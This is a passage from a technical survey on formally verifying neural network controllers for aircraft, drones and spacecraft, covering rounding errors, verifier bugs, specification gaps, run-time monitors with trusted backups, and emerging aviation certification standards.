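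One of Lin and colleagues' test cases is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the centerline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and chose error bounds wide enough to cover a given share of them. They could prove the aircraft safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the aircraft could leave the runway under the same controller, but not under controllers with other steering gains.

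The remaining 0.32% is not the probability of an accident, since an error outside the bounds doesn't necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. But if the aircraft used one image a second and the errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 6% chance of at least one such error. Real errors are probably not independent, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. Rain or low sun could also produce larger errors than any in the test set.

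Lin and colleagues compared their worst-case analysis with random simulation on a rover that navigates around obstacles. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid state, but the simulations missed many unsafe states that the analysis found. Because the rover's position error grows while it drives in the dark, they also used the analysis to calculate how long it could safely continue before turning on its headlights.

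The drawback of this method is the size of the grid. The taxiing problem needed about a million grid points and took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. The rover's neural controller needed 100 million points, and bounding the network over them with alpha-beta-CROWN took about half an hour. At 100 values per variable, a drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points. Set-based tools can handle more variables, but they are less precise. In a simplified version of the rover problem, the region that the tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

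Lin and colleagues' proof starts from a bound on the estimation error and doesn't deal with the images. A proof that includes the camera needs a mathematical description of every image the camera might take, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that no established method provides one. Like earlier researchers, they use a generative network, which produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. To keep the proof manageable, the earlier researchers reduced the images from 200 × 360 color pixels to 8 × 16 gray ones. The result covers every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but these may not include images of a patch of spilled oil.

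### Rounding and quantisation

Most network verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, and rounding can break even very simple properties. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use as an activation, always rises with x. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in standard 32-bit arithmetic. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input, 15.0000029, gives 0.9374999.

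The result can also depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Subtracting first gives 1. The usual file format for networks doesn't specify the order of operations, and graphics processors may switch between algorithms from one run to the next. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the verified network and the running program the *implementation gap*.

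In a stable loop, rounding acts like a small disturbance. If it changes the example's command by at most 0.000001, the state settles within 0.0000033 of zero, which hardly matters. Rounding matters more when the proof has no margin or the hardware rounds coarsely, as with *quantisation*, which stores numbers with only a few bits to save memory and time. Suppose the controller is f(x) = 0.5x and the actuator accepts only multiples of 0.1. Any x between −0.1 and 0.1 then produces a command of zero, so x grows by 20% a period until it passes 0.1. A command of 0.1 pushes it back to about 0.02, and the cycle repeats. The loop stays close to its operating point but never settles there. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, calls this region the "dead zone" and proposes proving that the Lyapunov function falls everywhere outside it. This would show that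 the state ends up near zero, but not that it converges to zero.

Rounding the weights can do more damage in networks that compute their output by repeating a calculation until it converges. In *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) tested one such network on handwritten digits. The calculation diverged with three- or four-bit weights and converged with five or more bits. The paper also derives a single condition on the weight changes that, if met, guarantees convergence. Training the network with the rounding included restored convergence at four bits.

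One direct remedy is to verify the program instead of the formula, but so far this works poorly. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct answers they knew. On average, the tools were right in 11% of cases, wrong in 3%, and inconclusive in the rest. Accounting for rounding in a network verifier's own bounds also reduces how much it can prove. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that the verifier GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of five networks once it accounted for rounding.

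In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) first prove that the loop stays safe indefinitely despite any errors in its commands up to a chosen limit. They then generate code whose rounding error provably stays below that limit. The code uses fixed-point numbers, which are stored as integers with an agreed number of binary places.

A safety rule can be provably safe and still have no tolerance for errors in how commands are carried out. For example, a robot that can only stand still or drive toward a wall will never hit it if it always chooses a speed too low to reach the wall before its next decision, and carries out each command exactly. But if it always moves slightly faster than commanded, it creeps forward even when ordered to stand still. Stopping earlier only postpones the collision, since an error of one millimetre per decision period uses up a one-metre margin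 in 1,000 periods. The rule becomes tolerant of such errors if the robot can also reverse.

Teuber and colleagues found a similar fault in a published rule for adaptive cruise control. The rule guaranteed safety only if the car braked at exactly its maximum rate, so they had to revise it before they could verify the network. They also verified two of the VerticalCAS networks.

| Network | Proof in exact arithmetic | Proof with command errors | Generating the code |
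|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three choices | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| VerticalCAS, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| VerticalCAS, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

The engineer does this work once per network, but the code that runs on the hardware may also need higher precision than usual. At a uniform precision, the VerticalCAS code needed 42-bit numbers, while networks normally use 32 bits. A looser error limit can reduce the number of bits needed. For the robot, the proof tolerated speed errors of up to 0.25, which allowed code with at most 17 bits that ran in less than half the time of the 32-bit version. But rounding and actuator errors count toward the same limit, so if rounding errors use all of it, there is no room for error in the motor.

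### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou's team reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark. The proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench*. No other tool had found a counterexample to expose the mistake.

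Zhou and colleagues built a test for such errors. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers nearly everywhere else, then kept only the 206 wrong answers that a strong search failed to find. A verifier that reports "verified" in any of these 206 cases must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known tools. But it covers only image-style classification, and a verifier that passes may still have other bugs.

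Two tools can disagree without either having a bug. The largest command of the two-ReLU network is exactly 0.5, so the statement "f(x) never exceeds 0.5" is true, but rounding could produce an output slightly above 0.5. The competition used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed this in 2026. A counterexample that needs the tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. For a controller, the practical remedy is to prove a slightly stricter limit than the machine needs.

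A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a second, much simpler program checks. Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. For example, anyone can confirm the Lipschitz bound for the two-ReLU network by multiplying out. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying an entire network verifier would be close to infeasible, while a small checker is simple enough to prove correct. Researchers have proved such a checker correct for Marabou's proofs. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

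Proofs can also be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes steps that the conclusion doesn't need. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. A larger limitation is that few tools produce proofs at all. In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, Marabou produced them and alpha-beta-CROWN did not. For other tools, *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) automatically checks the mathematical rules they use to compute bounds, but a program can still implement a correct rule incorrectly. A checked proof about a network also doesn't reduce uncertainty about the plant model, the timing or the sensors.

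### Specifications that miss the hazard

A verifier can prove a property that isn't enough to make the machine safe, such as the quadrotor benchmark's limit on altitude alone. No tool can detect a requirement that nobody wrote down. People who know the machine and how it can fail have to find the missing requirements, which is slow, and they can never be certain they have found them all.

Mistakes in units and scaling are easier to prevent. Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs before training, so its numbers differ from the plant's. Suppose the network in the running example receives x/4, and a verifier proves that its slope with respect to x/4 lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Its slope with respect to x then lies between 0.125 and 0.375, and at the lower end x grows by 7.5% a period. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between physical quantities and network inputs the *embedding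 gap*.

The competition benchmarks show how easily such a mistake could happen. In one version of a benchmark problem, the actuator's command is the network's output minus 10, and in another it is 11 times the output. The network files don't include these conversions, and each team has to translate the plain-text specifications for its own tool. Sasaki and colleagues' description of VerticalCAS includes commands to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per minute. At the benchmark's accelerations, a pilot in level flight would reach 1,500 feet per minute in about three seconds. If the target were 1,500 feet per second, the pilot would still be accelerating when the ten-second test ended. Sasaki and colleagues also write that the time to conflict falls by one each second, but their printed update rule adds one.

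Engineers can build the scaling into the network as extra layers, as in the docking benchmark, so that the verifier works in physical units. They can also write the specification in physical terms and have a program translate it. The specification language Vehicle does this, but it works with far fewer verifiers than its main alternative. For networks alone, the standard format that came into use in 2026 has a formal grammar and strict types, whereas the old format's rules were interpreted slightly differently in each tool. There is still no such standard for complete control loops.

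### How much a conditional guarantee is worth

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a sound proof about a mathematical network may not hold for the network as deployed. Shoukry warns in *CAREER*, a poster for a project on verifying AI-controlled machines, that a verified system may still fail because it differs from its model.

A simple calculation shows how serious this is. If the proof is correct, the machine can fail only when one of the conditions is false, so

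probability of failure ≤ probability that some condition is false

Suppose gusts exceed the assumed limit once in 10,000 flight hours. The proof then supports a failure rate no better than one in 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the one in a billion that aviation requires. To meet that requirement, the proof would have to assume a limit that gusts exceed less than once in a billion hours, and showing this by measurement alone would take as long as testing the aircraft itself.

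But moving the problem often makes it easier. Engineers can measure gusts, delays and camera errors separately, without flying the controller, and much of that data stays useful after they retrain the network. Test flights of the old network reveal much less about the new one. Engineers can also establish some conditions without sampling. Teuber and colleagues' code keeps its rounding error below the limit for every allowed input, and a designer can choose a computer that always meets its deadline. Testing also depends on future operation resembling the tests, and nobody can check that condition until someone states it in measurable terms.

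This reply is convincing for arithmetic and timing, which engineers control. It is less convincing for wind and wear, where they have to rely on data and perhaps on a monitor that detects violations during operation. It is least convincing for cameras, because nobody can yet describe the full range of images the assumption has to cover. In the taxiing example, the assumption covered 99.68% of observed errors. That claim can be tested, but the remaining 0.32% is far more than one in a billion.

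The list of conditions is also useful after an accident. If a machine with a correct proof violates the proved property, at least one condition must have been false. Shoukry's project includes methods for working out what caused the failure.

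## How engineers use a verification result

Engineers use a proof to set limits on where a controller may operate, and a counterexample as new training data. If the result is "unknown", they change the calculation, the limits or the network. While the machine is running, a monitor can check that it stays within the limits and hand control to a trusted backup if it does not.

### Operating limits from a proof

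Every proof about a closed loop covers a stated set of starting states and disturbances. Engineers can adopt that set as an *operating envelope*, the conditions in which they allow the controller to run. In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − f(x(t)), the output of the two-ReLU network never exceeds 0.5. If a disturbance also adds up to w to x each period, a large x is certain to shrink only if 1.2x − 0.5 + w < x, which means x < 2.5 − 5w. The engineer can therefore allow starting states below 2 with disturbances of up to 0.1, or starting states below 1.5 with disturbances of up to 0.2. Both envelopes are correct, and the engineer chooses between them based on the conditions the machine will face.

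Engineers can turn competition results into limits on when a neural controller may take over. JuliaReach proved the spacecraft docking rule only for halved starting speeds, so an operator could let the network take over only when each velocity component is below 0.14 metres per second. CORA's cart-pole proof would require the cart to start within 4 centimetres of the center instead of 10. Software can check these limits before it engages the controller. The controller may work well outside them, but nobody has proved that it does.

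Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, found the envelope during training. They trained very small networks on a modest set of starting states and tested each one on random starts and disturbances. If a network passed, they enlarged the set and trained again, until no network passed on a larger set. Their guarantee is statistical. They can say with 99% confidence that the controller fails in at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the tests. To support this guarantee, 459 random runs without a failure are enough.

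Cao and colleagues applied this to a quadrotor in two ways, with a network alone and with a network that corrects a linear controller. In simulation, the combined controller passed in all ten configurations and the network alone in seven, and the combined controller's verified sets were larger on average. In an indoor flight cage, however, the network alone completed a course of waypoints, while the combined controller crashed at both 50 and 100 commands a second. Cao and colleagues blame the linear part, which they had designed from an approximate model of the drone. The combined controller still performed better in a detailed simulation supplied by the manufacturer. In this case, the size of the verified sets was a poor guide to which controller would fly.

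### Counterexamples as training data

Suppose the actuator in the running example accepts commands of up to 1, and the engineer asks whether x shrinks from every nonzero start within 3. The verifier returns the counterexample x = 2.8, where the two-ReLU network commands 0.5 and x rises to 2.86. The expert's law, 0.5x, would command 1.4, which the actuator would cut to 1. The engineer adds the state 2.8 and the command 1 to the training data as a pair. Retraining might then move the network's two bends from ±1 to ±2, so that it commands 0.5x up to a limit of 1. The loop would then recover from any start below 5, the widest range possible with commands of up to 1.

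Engineers then rerun the verifier and repeat the process, called *counterexample-guided synthesis*, until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. According to Li and colleagues, this method usually needs a carefully chosen initial network and may still produce one that is hard to verify. A likely reason is that the method corrects only actual violations. A network can satisfy the property everywhere and still have bounds too loose for the verifier to prove the property.

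Retraining the controller is not always the right repair. A counterexample to a Lyapunov condition may call for a different Lyapunov function, and no retraining could fix the fastest VerticalCAS descents.

### When the answer is "unknown"

The simplest response to an inconclusive result is to split the starting set into smaller pieces and verify each one. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach found a proof this way for the double-pendulum controller that CORA could not settle, using 225 pieces, and that JuliaReach did so with 72. If splitting takes too long, the engineer can try a smaller envelope, as CORA's developers did for the cart-pole.

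The remaining option is to redesign the controller so that a proof becomes easier. Mandal and colleagues did this for spacecraft docking. Besides shrinking the network and the starting region, they made several less obvious changes:

- They replaced the network's smooth activations with ReLUs.
- They removed the current speed and the speed limit from its inputs, because these made irregular trajectories more likely.
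- They replaced the curved speed limit with a straight-edged approximation that errs on the safe side. With the 400 directions they used, it misstates a speed or distance by at most about 0.003%.
- They trained the spacecraft to dock within 0.25 metres, although the original requirement was 0.5.
- They rewarded progress in |x| + |y| instead of straight-line distance, to match the quantity used in their proof.

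These changes made it possible to prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. The proof only covers cases where the controller starts within 5 metres of the target, so something else has to fly the spacecraft to that point.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Robust training makes a network's commands less sensitive to small input errors. The older approach searches for a bad input near each training example and trains the network on it. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this mostly protects against the particular search used in training. The guaranteed worst-case performance of these networks was no better than that of ordinary ones. The gliding drone was a partial exception, but that comparison involved only one network of each kind.

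Wendl and colleagues train on sets instead. For each training state, their algorithm builds a zonotope containing all measurements within a distance ε of that state, then passes it through the network to get a set of possible commands. Training rewards good performance at the center of the set and penalizes the set's width. The resulting controllers could still be verified with measurement errors up to nine times as large as other training methods allowed.

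The 2026 reachability competition included a test of this idea. A robot with four state variables starts near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal square around the origin after 6 seconds. Its network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and issues a command every 0.2 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues give times for two controllers of the same size, one trained in the standard way and the other trained on sets.

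| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved, 135 s | Proved, 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved, 8 s |
| immrax, with continuous updates | No result | Proved, 33 s |

CORA had to split the verification problem repeatedly for the standard controller, while CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the other. CORA verified the other controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one. This speedup may be unusually large because the training method was built in CORA and penalizes the kind of set that CORA computes with. But CROWN-Reach represents sets differently, and it still verified the other controller six times as fast as the standard one.

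Making a controller more robust can worsen its performance, because a less sensitive controller may also correct deviations more slowly, as the running example does with a slope of 0.3. Wendl and colleagues saw the same effect in a drone that moves only up and down. The most robust version climbed more slowly and reached its goal later, and its guaranteed performance was worse when measurement errors were small. Training took nearly twice as long as usual, and about five times as long for the more elaborate version. An engineer can adjust the penalty on width to recover some of the lost performance.

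*Certified training* adjusts a network's weights to improve the verifier's own bounds. This is possible in alpha-beta-CROWN because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights. Suppose the verifier can prove only that a Lyapunov function rises by at most 0.02 on one piece of the state space. Training adjusts the weights to push that bound below zero, whether or not the function rises anywhere in the piece. If the bound stays above zero, the algorithm splits the piece and continues. Li and colleagues report that a network trained this way for a planar quadrotor was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

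### Handing control to a trusted backup

Some networks are too large to verify, and a verified one can still leave its envelope. *Run-time assurance* deals with both problems by limiting the network's authority during operation. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system was running. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple backup that engineers do trust, and a monitor that chooses between them. At each sample:

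1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out which states the plant could reach before the backup can act.
3. If the backup could recover from all of them, the proposed command goes to the plant.
4. Otherwise the backup takes control.
5. The monitor returns control to the learned controller once the state is well inside the safe region.

In the running example, suppose no command can exceed 1 in size and the backup applies 1.2x, cut off at ±1. It recovers any state within 5, which is its region of attraction. The monitor assumes nothing about the learned controller except the limit on its commands. In the worst case it commands −1 when x is positive, so that x becomes 1.2x + 1. This stays below 5 only if

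x < (5 − 1)/1.2 = 3.33

Control must therefore pass to the backup before x exceeds 3.33, although the backup can recover from much farther out. If the switch takes one extra sample, the learned controller can do its worst twice:

1.2(1.2x + 1) + 1 < 5, so x < 1.94

One period of delay thus costs over 40% of the range in which the learned controller may act.

A monitor that can read the proposed command before it takes effect can wait longer before handing control to the backup. If the two-ReLU network is in control at x = 4, its commands take x to 4.3 and then 4.66. The next command would take x to 5.09, so the monitor hands over at 4.66. The backup then needs 11 periods to bring x below 2.5, compared with three when it starts from 3.33.

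The rule for switching back needs as much care. Suppose the monitor returns control to the two-ReLU network as soon as x falls below 3.33. The network cannot recover from states beyond 2.5, so x rises past 3.33 again and the backup takes over again. The state stays safe but moves between 3 and 3.5 indefinitely, without returning to its operating point. Waiting until x is below 2 prevents this. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows switching back only when the system is both safe and stable.

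*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do the learned controller's job. A backup that only brings a racing drone to a hover would be enough for safety. The proof then covers the monitor and the backup, so the network can be any size. But a racing drone gains its speed by flying close to its limits, where a cautious monitor would intervene most often.

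### Changing the command as little as possible

A *safety filter* adjusts the learned controller's command instead of replacing the controller. In each control period, it searches for the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed, usually by solving a small optimization problem whose constraints come from a barrier function.

In the running example, suppose the filter must keep x at or below 4.5. At x = 3, a command of −1 would take x to 4.6, so the filter changes it to −0.9. The Simplex monitor would allow the original command, because 3 is below 3.33, and switch to the backup one period later. The filter's intervention is smaller, but it doesn't bring the state back. If the two-ReLU network is in control at x = 4.3, the filter raises its command from 0.5 to 0.66 and x reaches 4.5. From then on, the filter raises every command to 0.9 and x stays at 4.5. Like Park's reactor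 filter, this filter depends on an accurate plant model.

Drones add a complication because their commands affect position only indirectly. A drone that approaches a wall at 5 metres per second and can decelerate at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop. A filter that considered only the drone's current position would react too late. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) uses a barrier condition that also accounts for how fast the distance is changing. It also reports that tracking a planned path accurately does not by itself make a flight safe.

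*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) models the whole chain from torque to rotation rate, tilt, velocity and position. Its filter ran 250 times a second on a real quadrotor's onboard computer and acted on commands from a conventional predictive controller. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's state 240 times a second. In three flights among obstacles, the drone reached its goal without a collision.

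The most demanding trial took place on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights between 9 and 20 September 2024 in which software blended the pilot's inputs with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The trial shows that such software can work on a fast aircraft even when the commands would take it past its limits, but it did not test a neural controller, because the commands came from a person.

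### Checking reachable sets and certificates in operation

A monitor can also run a verifier while the machine operates. The verifier starts from the current state, a far smaller set than the whole operating envelope, and checks only a short time ahead.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried this on a simulated wheeled robot. Its network had learned to turn left from 100 demonstrations without obstacles. The researchers then put obstacles in the robot's way. Every 0.2 seconds, a reachability tool computed the set of positions the robot could reach over the next few steps under the network's control. If that set touched an obstacle, a conventional controller steered the robot around it, and the network resumed control once its reachable set was clear.

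With a look-ahead of 10 steps, the calculation met the 0.2-second limit on average, but a single late result at the wrong moment could still cause a collision. With 15 steps, it took 0.26 seconds. Looking farther ahead also made the monitor more cautious, partly because the enclosures grew. The backup was in control for 27% of the run with 10 steps and 32% with 30, and the run took about 11 seconds longer with 30.

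Checking a certificate can be faster. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) simulated one satellite approaching another, using a neural network as the barrier function. Their monitor, which doesn't need to examine the controller, uses the plant model and thrust limits to compute a region containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If this region touches the unsafe set, the monitor finds the part of the barrier's boundary that lies in between and checks the barrier condition there.

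Suppose the monitor samples every ε seconds and the fail-safe action needs h seconds. A check that starts at one sample finishes by the next, and its result must stay valid for another ε seconds, until the next result is ready. Each check must therefore look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. In the tests, the satellite's controller acted every 100 milliseconds, and checks that looked up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds on average.

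Verifying the same barrier functions in advance took 50 seconds for the smallest and 253 seconds for the next smallest. Verification of a larger one gave no answer after two hours, and the largest turned out to be invalid. The invalid one was still partly usable: the monitor found a violation in only 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, because most runs stayed away from the states where the barrier condition fails. It found violations in 181 runs when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues caution that the checks take longer near the edge of the certified region, where there is also the least time to react.

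A third approach uses the same grid method as Lin and colleagues, but recomputes the set of safe states during operation instead of offline. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) gives times on an embedded graphics processor with a power limit of 120 watts. One problem with three state variables took 15 milliseconds on a coarse grid and 355 milliseconds on a fine one. Cao and colleagues ran their quadrotor networks on a microcontroller that drew about a milliwatt and needed at most 0.26 milliseconds per command. The monitor can need a far larger computer than the controller, which is a serious obstacle on a small drone.

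### What the monitor itself assumes

A monitor replaces assumptions about the network with assumptions about the sensors, the plant model and the backup. In the running example, the switching point depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Backup recovers any state within | Switch before the measured x exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and sensors, no delay | 5 | 3.33 |
| Measurements wrong by up to 0.1 | 5 | 3.23 |
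| Pushes of up to 0.1 each period | 4.5 | 2.83 |
| Switch takes one extra period | 5 | 1.94 |
| Growth factor of 1.3 instead of 1.2 | 3.33 | 1.79 |

The last row shows how an error in the model can cause the whole arrangement to fail. If the engineer designed for a growth factor of 1.2 but the true factor is 1.3, the monitor waits until x reaches 3.33, exactly where the backup can no longer recover.

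Faulty sensors can give the controller, monitor and backup bad data at the same time. When the Delft racing drone's accelerometer overloaded, any monitor using the same state estimate would have been wrong too. Separate sensors reduce this risk, which is why a reactor's protection system has its own.

The backup needs its own proof or a long operating record, and it has to work from the states in which it will take control. Yang, Zhan and colleagues assumed that theirs was safe. It steers the robot counterclockwise around an obstacle at a fixed distance, using only that obstacle's position, so a second obstacle on the same side could make it fail. They also note that it might leave the robot somewhere from which the network cannot recover. A wheeled robot can stop and wait, but a drone's backup has to keep the drone flying, often with the same motors, battery and state estimate that were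 in use when the problem began.

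## What regulators and standards ask for

An engineer who has proved a property of a neural controller still has to persuade a regulator that the drone or reactor is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have published guidance on AI, but by late 2026 neither group had settled rules for a neural network that issues commands.

### The assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one claim about the whole system and breaks that claim into smaller ones until a proof, measurement or test can support each directly.

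For the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − f(x(t)) with the two-ReLU network, the main claim might be that x never goes beyond 1 if it starts within 1 of zero. Each supporting claim limits how much one source can add to the next value of x:

| Supporting claim | Most it adds to the next x | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The command is 0.5x between −1 and 1, and the plant's growth factor is between 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.8 | Proof about the network, measurements of the plant |
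| Disturbances never exceed 0.1 per period | 0.1 | Operating records |
| Measurements are wrong by at most 0.1, and the network's Lipschitz constant is 0.5 | 0.05 | Sensor calibration, proof about the network |
| Rounding and actuator errors change the command by at most 0.05 | 0.05 | Code analysis, bench tests |

The four contributions add up to exactly 1, which establishes the main claim. Two rows contain proofs about the network, and each proof needs a measurement to accompany it. A reviewer would look for the weakest row. If gusts could reach 0.15, x could reach 1.05 and the main claim would be false, although both proofs would still be correct.

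Published templates help engineers build such arguments for learned components. AMLAS, from the University of York, covers supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that AMLAS does not directly apply to reinforcement learning and adapts it, with a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision as the example.

### Why trained weights fit the usual method badly

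Conventional software assurance relies on tracing code to requirements. Under the main standard for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones and link every line of code to one of them. Tests based on the requirements must then exercise the code, and the worse the consequences of failure, the more thorough the tests must be. A line that no test reaches points to a missing requirement or to code that nobody asked for.

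Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer argue in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither half of this works for a trained network. Engineers cannot link a requirement to particular weights, because no one can tell what a weight is for. Coverage is also uninformative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. In the running example, a test at x = 0 runs every line of the network's code and returns the correct command, but does not reveal that the loop fails beyond 2.5.

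A proof over a set of inputs can partly replace coverage, since it rules out unwanted commands for every input in the set. It cannot fully replace tracing, because an engineer can prove that the network meets a requirement without knowing which weights are responsible. The proof therefore gives no information about behavior outside the requirements.

### Aviation: the European rules

Aviation standards grade equipment by the worst effect of its failure. Level A is for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. For large aeroplanes, the usual targets are fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one hazardous failure per ten million and one major failure per 100,000. These targets apply to the aircraft's functions. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, and the level only sets how rigorously engineers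 must develop and check it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by writing guidance. Its second concept paper, EASA's 283-page guidance from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2). It is built around *learning assurance*, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as an extension of ordinary development assurance to training data and model performance. An applicant has to do the following:

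- define the operating domain and show that the data represent it;
- test the network on independent data and give quantified bounds on how well it generalizes;
- show that it tolerates small input changes and abnormal conditions;
- show that converting the trained network into onboard code does not degrade it.

EASA initially accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at assurance level A or B. Placing a network inside a larger system doesn't by itself lower the assurance level it has to meet.

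Binding rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. The specifications are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation, as Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*. The comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that by September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal.

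EASA (2026) also released a draft third concept paper in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" (Level 3), where the human user may be remote or absent. This draft matters most for neural flight control, since the November proposal covers only systems that assist people or work with them. A drone that flies without supervision would probably count as Level 3, because nobody can check 500 motor commands a second.

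### The joint standard and the American approach

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a standard that both American and European regulators could accept, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to a presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only networks that learn by supervised training, do not change in service and rank no higher than level C. A second issue will add other techniques, including reinforcement learning.

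These limits exclude most of the drone controllers that researchers have flown. A network trained by supervised learning to copy a predictive controller could qualify, but the Delft racing network could not, because it was trained by reinforcement learning. Neither network could take over primary flight control on a passenger aircraft, where a failure could be catastrophic.

The draft standard adds a stage between the system's requirements and its software, in which engineers specify, train and verify the network. They must then show that the installed version keeps the trained network's performance. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026.

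The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a strategy, not certification rules. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the agency acknowledges aviation lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The FAA plans to start with low-risk uses, including drones and experimental aircraft, and with networks that do not change in service.

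Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. The network only advises the pilot, so it ranks at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed in writing on what evidence would be enough. The agreement shows that a network can pass through the existing process, but it is little evidence about whether a network that moves the controls could do so.

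The FAA has also told industry that it expects applicants to set requirements for a trained model's precision, behavior inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, statistical confidence, completeness of data, and sensitivity, which a Lipschitz constant bounds. The FAA's main complaint about the joint standard is that the standard concentrates on the development process and not on the finished network. A verifier examines the finished network, so proofs should suit the FAA's approach well.

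### Bounding the drone and grading the flight

Two other aviation documents call for much less evidence about the network. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, requires engineers to assure the monitor, the switch and the backup by conventional means, but not the complex function that they limit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, also assesses run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk, but still recommends new standards specific to AI.

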